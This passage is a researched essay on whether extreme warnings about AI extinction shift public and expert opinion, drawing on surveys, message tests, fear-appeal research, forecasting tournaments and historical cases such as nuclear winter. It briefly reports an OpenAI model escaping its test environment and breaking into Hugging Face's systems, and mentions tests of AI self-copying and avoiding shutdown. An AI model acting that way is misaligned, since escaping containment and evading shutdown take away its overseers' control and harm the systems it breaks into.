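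The largest change came from a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

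| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares had no control group, but people asked the same question twice in about an hour would otherwise probably give much the same answer, so the event very likely caused most of the rise. It is harder to tell whether the arguments persuaded people or whether they gave the answer that the speaker plainly wanted. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please the speaker. However, 40 people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. The survey asked about familiarity only at the end, when the talk could have changed how much people thought they had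 known beforehand.

The audience had also chosen to hear Soares argue that AI would kill everyone, and 93 per cent of them already agreed that preventing this should be a global priority. Soares was in effect evaluating his own lecture. Even so, the larger shift among newcomers is plausible and fits the older finding that extreme positions most influence people without settled views. A rise of 12 points among 15 newcomers is a reason to repeat the study on a random sample, with half attending a lecture on another subject.

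Noah Wilson reports a pilot study in which 52 per cent of readers said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them at least moderately more concerned about catastrophe, and 56 per cent said it had made them at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. But people are unreliable judges of what has influenced them, as the research on disruptive protest found, so asking whether their views have changed is a poor substitute for asking for those views before and after they read the article.

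### Which warnings do people say they would act on?

None of these studies measured whether people acted. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer by asking 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

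This method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly, but it gives only relative scores. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages still has to call one of them the least compelling, and so does someone who would never sign anything. The test therefore shows that a campaigner with room for one message should probably not choose extinction, but it can't show that warnings of extinction fail to move people.

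Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to much action, because people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. Their jobs give them a professional interest in showing that current messages fail and that better ones exist. But they have no obvious interest in playing down extinction, since they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

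Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the poor result. Terror management theory holds that people who are reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. Finally, they engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

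Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI. Their results fit the third explanation best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. Many Labs 4, a large multi-laboratory project, also failed to reproduce a standard finding of terror management theory. Extinction messages may do worse more because people cannot picture how extinction would happen than because it frightens them.

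A newer message test supports that reading. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August of that year, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first-round script cited the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced this appeal with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

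The comparison is loose because the scripts also differed in other ways. The second admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, for instance, and called AI "dehumanizing", while the first said that it made people dumber. Engagious gives no figures. Still, the appeal to famous names was weak, which is consistent with the AI Impacts poll, where expert opinion was the least effective argument.

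Engagious also found in the first round that people supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A warning of extinction can't do much to win support for a policy that people already like. It might make them care more about getting it, but focus groups can't easily measure that.

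### What research on fear has found

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly on health and safety. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Albarracín and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a person who had received one would score higher than a person from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time. The messages worked better when they told people how to avoid the danger and when they asked for a one-time action. Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfired.

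Other psychologists disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites Gerjo Kok and colleagues, who think fear works only in very rare cases, and describes critics' worry that fear makes people defensive.

The best-known theory of when frightening messages work is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* applies to messages about alcohol. In this model, people judge how severe a threat is, how likely it is to affect them, and whether they can do anything about it. If the threat seems serious and they see a way to avoid it, they try to control the danger. If they see no way to avoid it, they control their fear instead by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is manipulative, and calling the warning alarmist would be a convenient way to do that.

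Frightening messages about climate change have been less successful than those about health. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students a news article on global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire version. They found a similar result in a second experiment, in which 45 people first did a word puzzle that brought the idea of a just world to mind. Both samples were small, and scepticism increased only among people who held that belief or had just been prompted to think about it.

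Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One approach used gloomy messages to produce negative emotions. On average, none of the 11 reduced belief in climate change, which is evidence against a general backfire. The gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach. But they appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted through a tedious number-sorting task, in which each completed page paid for a real tree.

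The gloomy messages also took longer to get through than most of the others, so people may have had less time left for tree planting. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five approaches increased tree planting, including one designed to correct pluralistic ignorance but not the gloomy messages.

People can share a post in a second and show their friends that they care, whereas sorting numbers is dull work that nobody sees. The number of shares in a study, or of views on Coxon's resignation post, is therefore weak evidence of how many people would give up an evening or any money.

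Appeals to gentler emotions have the same problem. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter in the voice of a future person, in some cases their own child. The letters made parents more concerned for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations.

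### From concern to action

One reason concern often fails to become action is that a message usually affects behaviour through several steps, and its effect shrinks at each one. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, cites an average correlation of 0.64 between attitudes and intentions. Suppose a warning shifts attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, that this correlation is entirely causal, and that the link from intentions to behaviour has a strength of 0.4. Intentions would then shift by about 0.19 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.64) and behaviour by about 0.08 (0.19 × 0.4).

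An experiment needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift in attitudes, and about 2,700 to have the same chance of detecting the shift in behaviour. Powdthavee and colleagues had about 550 in each group, so their letters could have had a small effect on donations that the experiment missed. Most studies don't measure behaviour. Only one of the 54 articles on vaccination did, and in that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

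Another reason is that fear does not determine what people do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites psychologists who think the direct effects of emotions are "more mental than behavioral". A frightened driver can slow down, but someone frightened by a forecast of extinction might campaign for a treaty, work for the AI company that seems most careful, or spend more time with their children.

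Individual action also achieves far less against extinction than against disease. A vaccine protects the person who has it, whatever anyone else does. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that her signature on a petition would reduce that chance by one in ten billion. If she counts only her own life and values it at $10 million, signing is worth a tenth of a cent to her. If she counts eight billion people at $1 million each, it is worth $800,000. If her signature removes the same share of the risk, convincing her that the risk is 20 per cent would only double these figures. Whether she signs depends much more on whose lives she counts and whether she thinks petitions work.

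On this view, a campaigner who has already convinced people that AI is dangerous gains little by making the danger sound worse. Naming something specific they can do, and giving them reason to think others will do it too, would help more. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for extinction from AI, though a standard experiment could do so. Some people would read a warning, others would read the same warning with a specific request, and researchers would count how many in each group took the requested action.

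### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, making it a far larger test of high-end framing than any experiment. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 1989 study of viewers by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, and count the film among those that drew attention to an issue and mobilised the public. Their own theory might seem to rule out this success, but they argue that nuclear war was less remote from experience than an AI takeover is. Most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered bombed cities.

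But the film's effect on opinion is doubtful. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans by telephone just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views on nuclear policy. Many viewers probably had little left to learn from it, since most Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons and the House of Representatives had passed a resolution for one that May.

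Viewers could also accept everything in the film and disagree about which policy it supported. Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David in October, before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure nuclear war never happened. Campaigners for a freeze agreed with him about the danger but wanted nearly the opposite policy. Four years later Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Some writers give the film part of the credit, but Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw it, and the treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign.

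## Do extreme warnings move expert opinion?

Public warnings might move experts even less than *The Day After* moved its viewers, because experts know the arguments in their own field even better than those viewers knew the horrors of nuclear war. Surveys of AI researchers offer a way to check. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has asked them nearly the same questions since 2016, and two of her surveys fell on either side of the warnings of 2023.

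The first of these surveys ran in the summer of 2022, with 738 researchers, and the next in October 2023, with 2,778. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

### Before and after the open letters

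The main question asked for the probability of future AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some researchers instead saw a version that named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, or one limited to the next 100 years. Nearly all the researchers also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table gives the results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

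| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

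The warnings publicised in 2023 had no visible effect on the answers about extinction. Only 149 people answered the main question in 2022, so the true change in the mean could be anywhere from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The medians could also miss some change, since people tend to answer in round numbers. If anything, researchers became slightly less pessimistic in 2023. On the question about long-run effects, which far more people answered, the share who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

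The wording of the question had a larger effect than the publicity. Extinction from losing control of AI is only one form of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the answers are evidently rough estimates.

AI researchers changed their minds about timing. In 2022 they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023 they gave the same odds for 2047, although the date had moved by only one year in the six years before 2022. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is the obvious explanation. Researchers apparently came to believe that powerful AI was closer, but did not come to see it as more dangerous.

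Expert opinion about the danger had mostly shifted before the publicity of 2023. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, includes figures from 2016, when 49 per cent of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The figure was 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023, after the publicity. The median chance researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022. Years of argument by Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others may have contributed to these changes, but so may the ordinary experience of working with AI. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent in all three surveys, so many researchers already saw some danger in 2016, when Etzioni was telling readers that few experts did. The 2023 statement may have made such researchers more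 willing to sign their names to a view they already held.

### Who answers these surveys?

Critics think the surveys exaggerate researchers' concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because he objected to how the questions framed the subject, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many unworried researchers also declined, the results would overstate concern in the field.

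Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no special reason to take part, and their median was also 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because a question can influence respondents as well as determine who responds. Grace herself warns that some researchers may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than literal extinction.

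In the summer of 2024, a University College London survey asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Only 3 per cent named existential risk. About 11 per cent named malicious use, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Another 4 per cent wrote about alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk.

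O'Donovan and colleagues believe that Grace's questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and that their own result corrects a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. But the two surveys don't conflict, because Grace's measured belief and O'Donovan's measured something closer to salience. A researcher who is sure that AI will spread misinformation, and sees a 5 per cent chance that it will kill everyone, may sensibly name misinformation rather than extinction. O'Donovan's survey is also more exposed to bias from who chose to reply. Its stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses analysed came from about 4 per cent of those invited. Grace's 2023 survey had a 15 per cent response rate, helped by $50 payments.

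Newer surveys are hard to compare with either. Grace ran another round in 2024, but in late 2025 AI Impacts was still promising to release the results. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, over half of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similar. The share in Grace's 2023 survey was 41 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording, so any rise would be small.

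*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of one another's answers and can then revise their own. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, though a catastrophe can be far less severe than extinction. When asked for their three greatest concerns, they spread their choices widely, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27 per cent.

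The clearest sign that expert opinion has moved is a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster. The questions and samples differed, but the gap is large. It would still be rash to credit the warnings, because in the meantime AI had become much more capable and an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Individual experts have also changed their minds in public. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic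 researcher’s human extinction warning*).

### Four months of argument

Headlines and open letters give experts little to think about, so it is not surprising that they fail to change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more to consider in a tournament on existential risks that ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that 169 people took part, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning.

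Forecasts about extinction by 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. For the distant questions, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They also offered prizes for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts, which gave participants a financial reason to persuade one another.

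Four months of discussion made little difference to the gap between superforecasters and specialists. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The median was 3 per cent for specialists in AI and 4.75 per cent for specialists in existential risk generally. The groups of specialists were small, and the figure for those in AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 10 per cent.

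One possible reason was that participants had dozens of questions to answer and never examined AI closely. For a follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute chose 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them concentrate on that subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants, all experts in the field, lowered their median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, raised theirs from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high.

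The researchers found little sign that the two sides misunderstood each other, and the sides did not disagree much about the next few years. The researchers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do the most to bring the sides together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the sides by only about 1 point on average.

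Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose testers find evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent should raise it to 71 per cent, while someone who put it at 0.12 per cent should raise it to only 1.2 per cent. Both would be responding correctly, but their estimates would be further apart in percentage points than before. Raising the sceptic's estimate from 0.12 to 20 per cent would take evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

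The disagreement lies mostly in people's starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, that people respond to dangers as they appear, and that a claim without precedent needs very strong evidence. The worried group thought it natural to expect trouble from machines more capable than their makers. Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was about when it would be. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would by then have caused extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, against 40 per cent for the worried group.

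The exercise included only 22 people, all chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how a typical expert would react. People who had publicly defended an estimate may also have been reluctant to abandon it. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), the journal version, presents the exercise as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration. Still, its results are consistent with those of the tournament and the Harvard event, where none of the ten self-described experts in Kestin and Soares's audience raised their estimate.

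### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across these questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes. Most of the figures come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

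| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the general pace of progress, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller and concerns only that pace. The institute found no relation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

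Grace's respondents were also too cautious. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in three years. Anyone who thought the danger was low because they believed powerful AI was far away now has a reason to raise their estimate.

### Nuclear winter

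Extreme warnings can also influence experts by changing what they study. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer and broadcaster Carl Sagan, published a paper in *Science* on the smoke that burning cities would produce after a nuclear war. They calculated that the smoke could block enough sunlight to lower temperatures in continental interiors to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues added that they could not rule out human extinction.

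Sagan had described the findings in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, about eight weeks before the paper appeared, which made it easy to accuse him of campaigning. Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, thought the theory much too speculative to guide policy. Russell Seitz, a Harvard researcher, accused its supporters of putting politics before science.

Other scientists checked the calculation. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds, seasons or oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the climatologist whose remark about "scary scenarios" critics still quote, published results from a three-dimensional model. The cooling was much milder, more like autumn than winter, because oceans hold a great deal of heat and rain washes out some of the smoke. They wrote that a global apocalypse now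 had a "vanishingly low level of probability", although they still thought that failed harvests might do terrible harm in countries far from the war.

Later research complicated this correction. Official interest and funding first fell steeply, according to *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, which summarises a 2024 report from Johns Hopkins University. When scientists returned to the subject in 2007, they had climate models that could follow the smoke for years. In these models, sunlight heats the soot and lifts it above the rain, where it stays. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites a 2019 study that reran the 1983 scenario with modern models and present-day arsenals. It found that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would cause a real winter. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two to three years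 after the war. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, dispute how severe it would be, because in their simulations of a smaller war much less soot rises above the rain.

The disagreement is now mainly about smoke. The amount that reaches the upper atmosphere depends on how much there is to burn, what share of it burns, how much soot each tonne produces, and how much of the soot rises. If each of these four factors could be anywhere from half to double its best estimate, the highest possible amount is 256 times the lowest. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by a US National Academies committee at the request of Congress, identifies major uncertainties at every stage from explosion to climate. The committee wanted research groups to run their models on the same cases and compare the results. It also wanted scientists to focus less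 on the extremes and more on the whole range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as divided.

The charge of alarmism against Sagan was partly fair. He presented the results of a crude nuclear winter model with more confidence than they deserved. In January 1991 he also warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might damage harvests across South Asia, but the smoke never rose high enough to do so. The people who declared the nuclear winter theory discredited after 1986 were also overconfident, and their mistake lasted longer because few scientists were still studying the question.

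### RCP8.5

Sagan argued for his worst case, but in climate science an extreme scenario became standard without anyone having to argue for it. That scenario, RCP8.5, is one of four pathways that researchers prepared around 2010 so that climate modellers could work from the same assumptions. The number is the extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which would probably warm the planet by 4 to 5 °C. Its designers chose it from near the top of the range of published scenarios. About nine in ten of those without climate policy had less heating.

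Researchers who study the effects of climate change on crops, rivers or health usually want to compare a world with climate policy to one without. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that assumed no climate policy, so it was the natural choice for the second world, and many papers called it "business as usual". Researchers also favored it because strong warming is easier to distinguish from normal variation in the weather. Each of these decisions was reasonable, but together they led many readers to take RCP8.5 for a forecast, although its designers had picked it as an unusually high scenario.

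In *Nature* in January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked scientists to stop presenting RCP8.5, the high-emissions climate scenario, as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that it required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, although coal use had already levelled off, and that existing policies would lead to warming of around 3 °C. They still thought the scenario was useful for exploring unlikely dangers.

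Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year, replying that total emissions since 2005 had followed it to within 1 per cent. But the pathways barely differ in their first 15 years, so the match is weak evidence about 2100. A better defence is that thawing permafrost or an unexpectedly sensitive climate could produce the same warming from lower emissions. This justifies studying 4 °C of warming, as Kemp and colleagues want, but not calling RCP8.5 business as usual. In 2021 the IPCC judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low. The highest of the scenarios designed for the next generation of climate models has lower emissions than RCP8.5.

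Nuclear winter and RCP8.5 both influenced what a generation of scientists worked on, but neither extreme figure survived as the accepted best estimate. The main difference is that nuclear winter drew criticism sooner. Sagan and his colleagues had signed their claim and defended it in public, so their opponents knew whom to answer, and a better model appeared within three years. Nobody had claimed that RCP8.5 was likely, so critics had no claim to refute for most of a decade.

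The 5 per cent median from Grace's surveys could become a default in the same way. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. People who quote its 5 per cent as the current view of AI researchers are relying on answers from 2023, when respondents thought AI would probably not solve a Millennium Prize problem until 2050.

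## How did warnings of extinction from AI enter ordinary politics?

The median AI researcher gave about the same chance of extinction after the 2023 warnings as before them, yet by September 2026 senators from both parties were talking about the danger in public. Both can be true because people can start to voice an opinion without anyone having persuaded them of it.

### How silence breaks

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone,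 because nobody would be willing to be the second. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The same reasoning applies to voicing an unpopular opinion. Suppose 100 people privately think that AI could kill everyone, but each will say so only after a certain number of the others have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, all 100 end up speaking. A label such as "doomer" makes speaking harder. If it raises every threshold above 0 by just one, the first person still speaks, but the next now needs two others to go first, so the other 99 stay silent even though their beliefs haven't changed.

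If a share *r* of the group is speaking now, everyone whose threshold is *r* or lower will speak in the next round. The process stops when the share of people with such thresholds, *F*(*r*), equals *r*. A small difference in the spread of thresholds can greatly change the result. In a group of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about 4 people end up speaking if the standard deviation is 12, but all 100 do if it is 13. So a sudden outburst is weak evidence about the size of its cause.

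The economist Timur Kuran applied similar reasoning to revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argued that people who dislike their government hide their views while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. A government that seems secure can then collapse after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe later that year. In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 paper on those revolutions, Kuran wrote that East Europeans had misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed, which is pluralistic ignorance across a whole region. But both silence and sudden outcry fit this theory, so testing it requires independent evidence of what people thought before they spoke.

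Sudden agreement doesn't always reveal opinions people already held. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe "availability cascades", in which a claim can come to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Some listeners believe it because others appear to, and some who doubt it pretend to agree to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein count the American scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples, among the costly mistakes such cascades have produced. But they also think cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they give the struggle for black civil rights as one example.

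When many people suddenly start saying that AI could kill everyone, they may have thought so for years, may have recently come to believe it, or may want to fit in. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing what people say in public with what they say or do in private.

### An experiment in Pittsburgh

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, made that comparison for hostility to immigrants. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area and offered each of them a dollar to authorise a donation, at no cost to themselves, to a group that campaigns against immigration. They told half the participants that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 election, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Both statements were true. They also promised half the participants anonymity, and led the rest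 to expect that other local participants would see their choice.

| Participants heard that | Donated when anonymous | Donated when others might see |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

Among people who had heard about Clinton's victory, about a third of the willing donors held back when others might see. Hearing about Trump's victory closed this gap between public and private donations by raising the public ones, leaving private donations unchanged. It apparently made people who were already hostile to immigrants more willing to show it, without making anyone more hostile. Participants who had heard about Trump's victory also guessed, on average, that 50 per cent of local voters shared an anti-immigrant view, compared with an average guess of 43 per cent among those who had heard about Clinton's.

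In a further experiment, which measured the penalty for speaking, about 1,800 Democrats divided two dollars between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave significantly more to a person who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won than to other donors. Bursztyn and his co-authors explain that such a donor might only have been going along with the neighbours. So as an opinion becomes more popular, people are punished less for stating it, but stating it is also weaker evidence that they mean it.

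People in Pittsburgh changed their behaviour when they learned how many others held a view. A poll or a long list of signatures provides that information, while one person's opinion, however extreme, adds only one to the count. Extreme statements can have other effects, though. *Extreme Justifications Fuel Polarization* reports an online experiment in which people could split money equally or discriminate against a supporter of the rival party. Those who had read other people's extreme justifications for discriminating did so more often and gave more extreme reasons themselves. The effect was strongest when many others were already discriminating, which suggests that extreme arguments spread best where many people already act on similar views.

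### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in *Time* that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He expected that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and thought governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the article, and people in the room laughed.

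That reaction gives a fair idea of where the Overton window was. The one-sentence statement on extinction came two months later. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and politicians found them harder to laugh at. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter carefully. In November he hosted a summit at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

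Commentators soon said that the Overton window had moved. One wrote, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, that an extreme view had become "a mainstream talking point" within six months. The passage also quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who thought that people enjoyed being afraid. Her remark that "ghost stories are contagious" summarizes the theory of availability cascades.

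Nobody measured whether Yudkowsky's article made the May statement look moderate by comparison. Hinton gave a different reason for his own change of mind. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, he had believed that general AI was decades away and now thought it would come sooner.

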